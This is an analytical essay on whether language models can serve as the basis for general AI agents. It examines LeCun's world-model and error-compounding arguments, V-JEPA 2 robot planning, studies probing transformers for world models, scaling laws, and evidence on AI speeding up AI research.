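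The bet would gain support if one network learned many dissimilar environments in succession, mastered the later ones faster and kept its earlier skills. Another superhuman game player wouldn't vindicate it, because AlphaZero reached that level in 2017 and its successor MuZero needed separate training for each game. Testing whether text is the wrong starting point would still require comparing Silver's agent with one built on a language model, in an environment new to both, with the same rewards and computing budget. The agent built on a language model should lead at first. Sutton's bitter lesson predicts that Silver's agent will overtake it as experience accumulates. If that never happens at any affordable computing budget, Patel was right about where to begin.

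## The argument that agents need a model of the world

Sutton expects a learning agent to build a model of what its actions cause. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in late 2025 and now chairs AMI Labs, centres his case against language models on the need for such a model, but he thinks a machine can learn most of it by watching. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), he points out that babies learn a great deal about how objects behave in their first few months, when they can hardly affect anything.

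The fullest recent statement of his position comes from LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation with James Manyika of Google in the journal Dædalus. Together with his talks, it gives an argument with four premises:

1. To act well in a new situation, an agent has to predict what its actions will do. It needs a world model, which takes the state of the world at time t and a possible action, and predicts the state at time t + 1.
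2. Text contains too little of the physical world to teach such a model.
3. A language model produces its answer one token at a time without searching for a good one, so its errors accumulate.
4. Sensory data are full of details that nobody can predict, so a system should make its predictions in an abstract representation that leaves those details out.

LeCun concludes that language models are useful but won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that the field still needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs". He repeated this at a Paris conference in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

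The claim that acting requires prediction is the least open to dispute of the four, provided it covers only unfamiliar situations. LeCun himself says that an experienced driver mostly acts without deliberating.

### What text leaves out

LeCun often compares the text used to train a chatbot with the visual data a child takes in. In his July 2026 version, reported in French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, all the public text on the internet comes to about 10^14 bytes, roughly the amount of data that reaches a child's visual cortex in four years. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds, so this assumes 1.7 million bytes per second. His 2024 estimate for the child was ten times as high.

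On the newer figure, the amounts of text and visual data are equal, so comparing them can't show that there is too little text. Bytes are also a poor measure of how much there is to learn, because consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical, whereas somebody chose every sentence on the internet.

LeCun's better argument is that people don't write down what everyone already knows, so most of what a baby learns about objects is missing from text. Fridman replied that text contains this knowledge indirectly. If someone knocks over a mug, the jokes that follow imply that mugs fall and break, and a reader of enough jokes could piece together the physics. LeCun agreed that a model could learn from text that people can't get from New York to Paris by snapping their fingers, but he expects it to fail in more complex situations that nobody has described.

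The Straits Times opinion column *The next AI race exposes the limits of language* (2026) says language models have turned out "far more grounded than critics expected". It also notes that people often cite Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that language is the best path to intelligence. Keller is a weak example because she still had touch, which LeCun thinks carries about as much information as sight.

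### The error formula

LeCun's best-known argument is about errors. His original posts survive on a Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.01, as in the Tower of Hanoi example, success falls to 37% after 100 steps and to 0.7% after 500. Training can reduce e, but halving it only doubles the number of steps the model can complete at a given success rate.

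If the system catches and repairs 95% of its errors as soon as they happen, the rate of lasting errors drops to 0.0005 per step, and success at 500 steps rises to 78%. Success still declines along the same curve, but 20 times more slowly, and it is down to 8% at 5,000 steps.

Repairing errors later changes the shape. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. If the system leaves the track with probability e at each step and returns with probability r, its chance of being on track after n steps is

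Pₙ = r/(r + e) + e/(r + e) · (1 − r − e)^n

The last term soon vanishes, which leaves a success rate that doesn't depend on length. The table uses e = 0.01 throughout and r = 0.2 in the final column.

| Steps | No repair | 95% of errors repaired at once | 20% chance of recovery at each later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 78% | 95% |
| 5,000 | effectively 0% | 8% | 95% |

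The column that applies depends on both the task and the model. An agent can revise a report until submitting it, so only the final version counts. But if the agent pays the wrong supplier, it may not be able to recover the money when it notices the mistake forty steps later.

### Which assumption fails

The formula assumes that every step is equally likely to introduce an error, and that errors are independent and never corrected. LeCun told Fridman that independence was "a very strong assumption", but PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* describes him presenting the slogan again in September 2025.

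In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that every token is equally likely to be wrong. Drawing on earlier studies, they argue that only 5–10% of tokens depend on distant context, and that the others become easier to predict as the text grows. But concentrating the errors in a few tokens doesn't help by itself. At an average error rate of 1%, a 500-token answer contains five errors on average. If all of them fall on 45 key tokens, each key token has an 11% error rate, and the chance of getting all 45 right is 0.5%, slightly worse than the 0.7% chance of an error-free answer when every token is equally risky. The argument therefore also depends on the hypothesis that the number of key decisions grows more slowly than the text. That is plausible for an essay with one thesis, but they haven't measured it directly.

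In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how errors build up. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but the chance that it had made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns.

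Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes on later ones, and larger models were no more resistant. So the errors weren't independent, and ordinary models do worse than LeCun's formula implies because each mistake makes later ones more likely.

Reasoning models didn't have this problem. In a single turn, GPT-5 completed more than 2,100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and DeepSeek's R1 more than 100, while DeepSeek-V3, without reasoning, couldn't complete four. Sinha and colleagues also find reason for optimism in LeCun's own formula. A small gain in accuracy per step, from 99% to 99.9%, extends the length at which a model succeeds half the time from 69 steps to 693. This may help explain why the length of tasks that agents complete has grown rapidly.

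An early forum debate, *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, contains a likely explanation for the difference between the two kinds of model. A model trained only to imitate people has seen few mistakes like its own. If it writes that White has lost a queen when the queen is still on the board, it continues as if that were true, because chess books rarely contain such errors. One participant thought that fixing this would require a vast collection of model mistakes with their corrections, and doubted that anyone would ever have one. Training by reward produces something close to it, because the model learns from its own attempts, including those where it made a mistake and recovered. This fits the finding by Zhu and colleagues that reward-trained agents recover better from mistakes.

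The assumption that errors are permanent therefore fails most clearly. How many errors a model can repair without help is less certain. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) argues that correction without outside feedback is limited, and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to fix. An agent that can run a test after each change is better able to repair its errors than one that can only reread its own text.

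Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took error correction to an extreme. They used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which needs 1,048,575 moves, and gave every move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without extended reasoning. Each call saw only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The software threw away overlong or badly formatted answers and kept sampling until one answer led every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and has one rival, the right one wins with probability

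p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

Setting k = 3 reduces an error rate of one in a thousand to about one in a billion, and the system completed all the moves without a mistake. This result refutes the idea that generating text token by token limits how long a task can be. It isn't evidence of planning, because the researchers supplied the strategy and voting works best on short answers that can match exactly.

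### Predicting without the pixels

LeCun argues for abstract prediction because video is harder to predict than text. A language model can give a probability to every possible next token because its vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, and much of what changes between frames, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree, is unpredictable. Some developers cut video into small squares and feed them to a large model as if they were words, but LeCun says this doesn't work very well. He prefers predictions that leave out detail, such as those of the gas law PV = nRT, which gives the pressure of a gas without tracking where its molecules are.

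His alternative is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe the best-known version, which LeCun helped to develop at Meta. Training goes as follows:

1. Software divides a video clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible blocks into vectors, lists of numbers that represent their content.
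3. A second network, the predictor, receives these vectors and the positions of the hidden blocks, and predicts the vectors of the hidden blocks.
4. A copy of the encoder, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the original's, processes the whole clip and supplies the target vectors.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to reduce the difference between the predicted and target vectors.

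In symbols, training minimises

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − Ē(y)‖₁

where x is the clip with blocks missing, y is the whole clip, E is the encoder, Ē is its averaged copy, P is the predictor and Δ marks the hidden positions. The double bars add up the absolute differences.

A next-token predictor has to match the token that came next, whereas a JEPA has to match a vector from a network that is also learning. This lets the JEPA's encoder leave out unpredictable details. But if the encoder gave every clip the same vector, the predictions would be perfectly accurate and useless. LeCun calls this collapse, and the slow-moving copy in step 4 is meant to prevent it.

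Language models, like JEPAs, build abstract representations in their inner layers, and both can be made of transformers, as V-JEPA 2 is. The two methods differ in where training measures the error. Training penalizes a language model for every detail of the text that it fails to predict, but penalizes a JEPA only for failing to predict details that its encoder has kept.

### A robot that plans one move ahead

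Meta's researchers trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze the encoder and trained a new predictor on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, together with a record of the arm's movements. The result, V-JEPA 2-AC, takes the current image, the arm's position and a possible movement, and predicts the vectors for the next image.

The robot receives its goal as a photograph and plans by solution search. The software samples 800 possible movements, predicts the outcome of each, and scores each movement by how far its predicted outcome is from the goal in the abstract space. It samples again around the best ones, for ten rounds in all. The robot then makes the chosen movement, takes a new picture and plans again.

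The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that weren't in the training data, with ten attempts per task in each laboratory. They compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
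| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2-AC did better than Octo with far less robot data. Octo had learned from more than a million robot recordings before the researchers trained it on the same collection of arm videos. The result is good evidence that training on video can replace a lot of training on robot data.

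In one laboratory, the researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a video generator. It never succeeded in picking up and placing an object, and needed four minutes to choose each movement, against 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC. The abstract representation clearly makes planning faster. It is harder to judge whether it also improves the predictions, because the planner could test only a tenth as many movements per round with Cosmos. The two models tied at 20% on grasping a box, although Assran and colleagues say theirs did better on every skill.

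In this comparison, V-JEPA 2-AC planned only one movement ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers did the longer-range planning themselves by supplying two intermediate photographs, one of the robot holding the object and one of the object near its destination. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked.

V-JEPA 2-AC's predictions also become less accurate the further ahead they extend, because the system feeds each prediction back in to make the next. LeCun's objection to accumulating errors therefore applies to his own design as well. The system limits these errors by taking a new picture after every movement, much as a language-model agent reads the result of each tool call.

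### Othello, Manhattan and the planets

An agent may not need a different architecture to get a world model if predicting the next token can produce one by itself. Three experiments have tested whether it can, using transformers trained on a single kind of sequence.

The most encouraging result is Othello-GPT, from 2022. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. They then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the state of each square from the transformer's internal activity. The best probe was wrong about 2% of the time when the transformer had been trained on randomly generated legal games, and about a quarter of the time when it was untrained. When the researchers changed the internal activity to represent a different board, the transformer's predicted moves changed to suit that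 board. According to *Transformer*, the network represented the board and used that representation to play.

In a 2024 study, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi directions in Manhattan and tested whether the models' answers were consistent with any possible map. Nearly every turn the models proposed was legal, but the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets that don't exist, some passing over others. When the researchers forced detours at 1% of turns, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100% to about two thirds.

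In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and other colleagues trained a transformer to predict orbits in simulated solar systems, which it did very accurately. They then trained it briefly on a related task, predicting the gravitational force on a planet. If the model had been using Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², to predict orbits, it should have learned this task easily. Instead, the formula that best fitted its answers was nonsense, and it changed with the sample of solar systems. LeCun's favourite example of a good representation is the Sun-centred solar system, which explains why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. The orbit study shows that a network can predict accurately without finding such a representation. JEPA could have the same problem, because it also learns by predicting.

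The three results are compatible because the studies measured different things. The Othello study looked for a representation of the board inside the network, the Manhattan study tested whether the network's behaviour fitted a single map, and the orbit study tested what the network carried over to a new problem. The training data also mattered. Probes recovered the board much less accurately when the Othello network was trained on championship games, and Manhattan models trained on random routes handled detours better than those trained on the shortest routes. Experts rarely reach strange positions, so training a network only to copy experts does little to make it represent those positions. This supports Sutton's and LeCun's suspicion of pure imitation, but the remedy is more varied data, not necessarily a new architecture.

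These small networks show what next-token training can produce, but they don't show what a frontier language model contains. The planning results from 2026 are more direct evidence about large models. To solve the problems with disguised names, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to keep track of how each action changed the situation, which is what LeCun says a world model is for. But those worlds were small and their rules were written down, so the results don't show that a language model could predict how a half-full mug will tip.

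### World models and robots in late 2026

Companies use "world model" for two kinds of product. One generates images of a world that a user or an agent can move through. The other predicts consequences in an abstract space and does not have to produce images.

Google's Genie 3 and World Labs' Real-Time Frame Model generate images. An agent can explore a Genie 3 world for a few minutes, but it can do little beyond walking and jumping. World Labs, which the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li co-founded, raised $1 billion in 2026 at a reported valuation of $5 billion, according to Transformer. The company itself says image-generating systems like these are limited to "what a viewer would see, not what is". LeCun said in Paris that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in the real world", so in his view these companies are repeating the mistake he sees in language models.

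AMI Labs is working on abstract prediction and, according to Transformer, has no plans yet to earn revenue. LeCun says V-JEPA models can already flag physically impossible events in a video, but that is a long way from a general agent. Outsiders have little information, and TechCrunch ran the headline "World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets" in September 2026.

Oliver Cameron, who runs the company Odyssey, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents", which would put them several years behind language models. These models also need data that is harder to find than text, so start-ups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry.

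Other developers build robot controllers out of language models. These vision-language-action models are pretrained on text and images, then learn to output movements. Google DeepMind's RT-2, an early example from 2023, succeeded in 62% of unfamiliar situations, compared with 32% for its predecessor. Knowledge from the web therefore does help a robot, although RT-2 had learned from images as well as text and still needed robot data. The comparison with Octo doesn't settle which approach is better, because Octo was given its goals in those tests as photographs, without any language.

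The two approaches may also merge. When Meta's researchers connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model, the combined system answered questions about videos better than other systems of its size on several tests. They suggest doing the same for robots, so that people can state goals in words. Language models would then be one component of an agent, even though LeCun calls them a dead end.

### Does the argument reach beyond physical tasks?

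LeCun's case is strongest for agents that handle objects. The information missing from text is mostly physical, and the difficulty of predicting every detail arises in video. "In language, it's not too much of a problem," he told Manyika. For an agent that works on software or refunds, his remaining argument is that it must foresee consequences and search for a good plan.

LeCun says that a pure language model does no search, and that systems which generate many answers and choose the best use "a very primitive form" of it. He would rather improve one answer step by step in an abstract space. That may be more efficient, but his own example, V-JEPA 2-AC, also generates hundreds of candidates and keeps the best, so it doesn't yet show that his approach is more efficient.

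Foreseeing consequences matters in every kind of work, but an agent can sometimes find out what an action does by trying it. A coding agent can copy a program, change the copy, run the tests and discard the copy if they fail. An agent can also write its own world model as a short program that predicts the result of each move in an unfamiliar game. Some actions can't be undone, and these include digital actions as well as physical ones. A robot can't undo dropping a mug, a refunds agent can't take back an insulting email, and a coding agent can't restore a live database it deleted if there is no backup. The argument therefore depends more on whether the agent can easily test an action and undo it than on whether the task is physical.

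Irreversible actions in an office still differ from those in a kitchen, because people have written far more about how customers react to insults than about how a particular stack of plates will slide. Transformer reports that supporters of world models think language agents are unreliable on long tasks because they have a poor grasp of cause and effect. If they are right, agents with better feedback and longer memory should still fail to foresee the side effects of irreversible actions, even in office work.

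## The case that language models are a basis for general intelligence

Kambhampati, Sutton and LeCun each name something that language models lack, whether a dependable way to plan, learning from experience or a model of the world. Researchers who hold the basis view reply that language models have already acquired some of each and will acquire more. Their case has four premises:

1. To predict human text well, a model has to represent the people, things and events that produced it.
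2. The abilities of language models have risen steadily as developers have added computing power and improved their methods.
3. Critics have repeatedly announced limits that later models passed.
4. Developers have added missing parts, such as memory and tools, without replacing the model at the core.

The conclusion that the same process will lead to general agents is an extrapolation, so its strength depends on what has driven progress so far.

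### What better prediction brings

Suppose the training text includes a student's solution to a physics problem, and the next token is a digit of the answer. A model that can predict only that some digit comes next gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1. A model that can do the physics might give the correct digit 0.95. The loss in bits is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability given to the actual next token, so if the student's answer is correct, the loss is 3.32 bits for the first model and 0.07 for the second. If the student got the answer wrong, predicting the digit would also require some knowledge of the mistakes students make.

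Predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A scientist reporting an experiment has already seen the result, but a language model has to predict it from the description of the method. Predicting the training text as well as possible would take more knowledge than any one of its writers had.

Real models are far from that ideal. If one token in 10,000 is a digit of this kind, learning the physics lowers the average loss by only about 0.0003 bits per token. Training therefore pushes the model only weakly towards the physics, and a shortcut that predicts nearly as well removes most of that push. The transformer that predicted orbits without Newton's law presumably found such a shortcut.

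Developers call the average cost pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes it as a measure of how well a model can compress text before any reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. *Algorithmic progress in language models* starts from a standard formula for how loss falls:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers fit the other constants to experiments. If α is 0.3, a model with ten times as many weights halves the A/N^α term. Under this formula, improvement never stops suddenly, but each further reduction of the same size takes a larger increase in weights or training tokens than the last.

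The formula predicts loss, which is not the same as ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never output the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, another way of expressing loss, but could still be extremely capable. Kaplan compared the loss of real models with their scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists some of the figures:

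| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four, but it scored below both reasoning models, o1 and o3. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning.

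Better prediction therefore can't explain all the recent progress. Trial and error produced much of the improvement, so Sutton could also cite this table in support of his view. But the networks behind o1 and o3 had learned from text before the trial and error began, and no system has reached a similar breadth without doing so first.

### How fast models are improving, and why

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This means perplexity was falling by about 2% a year and is now falling by about 14% a year.

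Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from reasoning and training after pretraining. The recent drop in perplexity is less certain than it looks, because the sample of code is small and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact.

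Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss curve and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In a comment on backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models could have used more. Kaplan's account still differs from the earlier history. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, but that growth in computing power had contributed even more.

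Computing power still matters. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on it in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The benefit of better methods also often depends on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments comparing the transformer with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in training runs of 10^15 operations and 28 times as efficient at 10^17. So the credit can't be divided neatly between algorithms and computing power.

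The most detailed outside evidence on the pace of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but say they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. AECI scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4.

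*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Extrapolations depend heavily on that judgement, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said that publishing this evidence could speed up other developers.

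METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below half, using a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of research labour, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. If the company also doubles the computing power for experiments, the rate of progress doubles. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become more productive would have a strong incentive to buy them more computing power, so some of the acceleration should have come from the extra computing power.

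Saying "twice as fast" also assumes that a point on the index represents the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. If your chance of outscoring someone on a mathematics test rises from 50% to 73%, and then to 88%, those are equal steps on a scale built from winning chances, but you may not have learned the same amount of mathematics in each. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of four measures, but according to the post, measures of this kind may share the same flaw.

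The evidence that models are improving is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate of improvement. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, where Kambhampati and Sutton would expect training by reward to work. It supports the second premise but doesn't resolve their objections about the rest.

### Limits passed and limits that remain

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, illustrates the third premise. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that GPT-2 scored 32.4%, when guessing would give 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so there was little room left for improvement. Later models also largely solved the disguised planning problems that defeated GPT-4.

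This record is a good reason to doubt any claim that language models will never do a particular thing. It is weaker evidence that nothing will stop them, because it includes only limits that models have already passed. Developers can also train models towards tests that a program can score, so models are likely to pass those tests first.

Enthusiasts have a poor record too. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, and the New York Times called it the embryo of a computer that would one day walk, talk and be conscious. Transformer recounts that most of the field had turned to hand-written rules by 1971. Rosenblatt's general approach eventually succeeded, since every large language model is a neural network, but it took half a century and many new ideas.

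Progress has also been uneven. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored highest on Epoch's capabilities index and led on mathematics benchmarks, but not on software engineering. An average can hide a weakness that would stop an agent from doing a whole job. People are uneven too. Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research told Transformer that humans may not be better learners in general, only better at learning what matters in the human world. That is a fair point about the word "general", but an agent that does human work still needs to learn what matters in the human world.

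The fourth premise describes the past decade accurately. Developers have connected models to search engines, programming tools and files of notes, and have trained them with reinforcement learning, while keeping a pretrained network at the core. But none of these additions lets the weights keep learning from one user's corrections. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, thinks learning this way will require a new foundation model, and the ease of adding a search tool is little evidence against his view.

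### Three versions of the claim

Supporters of the basis view disagree about what language models still need. In the *scaling-alone* version, existing methods will be enough with more computing power and data. In the *missing-idea* version, scaling will be enough once researchers add one or two new ideas. In the *successor* version, language models will do the research that finds whatever comes next.

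The claim that scaling up text prediction is enough for general intelligence is the hardest to defend. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower, because o3 used a newer method. The supply of text is also limited. In the loss formula, if the amount of training text, D, stops growing, even an infinitely large model can't get its loss below E + B/D^β. LeCun's estimate of 10^14 bytes of public text is about 25 trillion tokens, at four bytes per token. A developer that had used 10 trillion could find 2.5 times as many, which would reduce the B/D^β term by about a quarter if β is 0.3. Training by reward generates its own data, so the supply of text doesn't limit ability, but a developer who uses it is relying on more than scaled-up text prediction.

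Chips may run short too. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) forecast that growth in training compute would slow by around 2029 for lack of investment or manufacturing capacity. It estimated that AI chips already took up about 15% of that capacity, so their share could double fewer than three times before reaching 100%.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI whose early work showed the power of scaling, calls 2020 to 2025 "the age of scaling". In remarks quoted by Transformer, he says the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". This fits Kaplan's account of recent progress, in which better algorithms contributed more than computing power. Sutskever's remark counts against relying on scaling alone, but not against language models, which the new research could improve.

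Bakshi (2026) makes a more sweeping objection in *What General Intelligence Requires*, which lists 23 constraints on general intelligence, at levels ranging from computation to law and economics. Bakshi argues that none of these levels reduces to another, and concludes that neither scaling alone nor any single advance in architecture can produce AGI. That doesn't follow, because a single architecture might satisfy constraints at several levels. Economics doesn't reduce to neuroscience, for example, yet one kind of brain lets people trade, testify in court and bring up children.

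Demis Hassabis holds the missing-idea version of this view, or something close to it. He gives roughly even odds that AGI needs one or two more big ideas and not just "some innovation". This is hard to test because nobody has defined how big a big idea is. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards might count as one, in which case scaling alone had already failed by the time of o3. But if it was only "some innovation", a method for continual learning might be too. OpenAI is also preparing for the possibility that it needs new ideas, and recently hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, to study new architectures.

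In the successor version of the argument, language models only have to be good at AI research. Larsen and colleagues think further training may be enough to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build smarter systems. Lorica reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

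Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code volume is a poor measure of research, though, and Anthropic says that AI can't yet design its own successor and that this outcome isn't inevitable. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Two models that Epoch AI tested in October also failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one.

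The successor version and the component view could both be true. Suppose a team of language-model agents finds a module that learns from every working day without forgetting. Engineers attach it to a language model, and the result can learn any job. The successor version would be right that language models could find the missing part, and the component view would be right that they needed it.

If the agents instead discovered a network that worked better without a language model, the replacement view would be right about the core of general agents. It would be wrong only about language models being a detour, since they would have led to the discovery. Evidence that AI speeds up AI research therefore can't show whether a general agent will be built on a language model.

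### Can fixed weights produce a new concept?

Yuan Cao of Unreasonable Labs doubts that language models could make such a discovery alone. Cao told Transformer that a language model is "a very, very dense net". More data and weights make the mesh finer, but some holes always remain. In Cao's view, people get past the limits of what they know by constantly revising a graph of concepts, which may be how our ancestors arrived at ideas such as number and entropy. A language model can't do this because its architecture and weights are fixed.

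Symbolic AI, which Cao wants to combine with language models, had the opposite weakness. In the 1970s, researchers interviewed doctors about bacterial infections and turned the answers into a program with hundreds of if-then rules. People could follow the program's reasoning, but the rules left out whatever the doctors knew but couldn't put into words. In a combined, or neurosymbolic, system, the language model would supply much of that unstated knowledge.

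Cao's conclusion doesn't follow from the weights being fixed. A computer can run a new program without changing its processor, because the program is in memory. Similarly, an agent with fixed weights can define a concept in its notes, work out what follows from it and use it again next week. A neurosymbolic system also has a fixed part, the procedure that revises the graph.

A narrower, more convincing objection is that an agent has to reread its notes each time it uses a concept defined there, and has to define the concept in terms the model already understands. An experienced doctor, by contrast, recognises a familiar disease without going through a list of symptoms. Concepts that exist only in notes may be too clumsy to build a new science on, even if nothing rules them out in principle.

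Little public evidence supports Cao's approach. Unreasonable Labs says that an engineer asked its system for a strong, flexible and light 3D-printed sheet, and that the system successfully suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's writer and editor gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary language model, and got a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had been publishing papers on such lattices for decades, so neither result shows that a machine invented a concept.

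### When does it stop being a language model?

A company could change its agent one step at a time. It could add tools and notes, then spend more on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. Later it could train the network to predict several tokens at once, add a module that updates the weights every night, and use a JEPA for planning. At some point "language model" would become a misleading name, but it is hard to say at which step.

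The training objective is a poor guide to what counts as a language model. Larsen and colleagues raise this problem for a proposed limit on perplexity, asking what would happen if a company stopped training for next-token prediction and had the model predict several tokens at once or fill in hidden ones. Few people would say either change created a new kind of system. The architecture doesn't help much either, since LeCun offers V-JEPA 2 as an alternative to language models even though it is made of transformers.

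It makes more sense to ask where the system's ability comes from, which researchers could test by training the same agent again without the text pretraining, keeping the other parts and the total computing budget the same. If the new agent lacked most of the original's abilities, the language model was their basis, but if it soon caught up, the text was only a convenient start. Nobody is likely to run this experiment on a frontier model, but smaller versions would be affordable.

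Without a criterion like this, neither the basis view nor the component view can be shown to be wrong, because any successful addition could be called either an extension or the missing part. Both sides could avoid this by agreeing now on what counts as known means. A reasonable list for December 2026 would include larger pretraining runs, more training by reward, better tools, longer context windows, written notes, and training on images and sound. It would exclude lasting changes to the weights from one user's corrections, a separately trained world model that chooses the actions, and a core trained without human text. The basis view would then be wrong if agents with everything on the list kept failing at unfamiliar jobs that people learn in a month, and adding something not on the list let them succeed.

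## What evidence would tell the positions apart

If agents given every known method still couldn't learn an unfamiliar job in a month, that would count heavily against the basis view. Few actual results are that clear. Most are successes or failures on a particular test, and each side can usually explain them afterwards. A result helps decide between two positions only if their supporters gave it different probabilities beforehand.

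### How far a result should move opinion

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

odds after = odds before × P(result | view A) / P(result | view B)

As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose an observer considers the basis view and the replacement view equally likely. An agent then masters an unfamiliar bookkeeping job, which had a probability of 0.8 if the basis view is right and 0.1 if the replacement view is right. Because success was eight times as likely under the basis view, the odds in its favor rise from 1:1 to 8:1, and the observer should now give it a probability of about 89%.

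But if the job closely resembles exercises in the training data, the agent might have succeeded from memory even under the replacement view. That raises the probability of success under that view from 0.1 to 0.5. The ratio falls to 1.6, and the same success raises the probability of the basis view to only about 62%.

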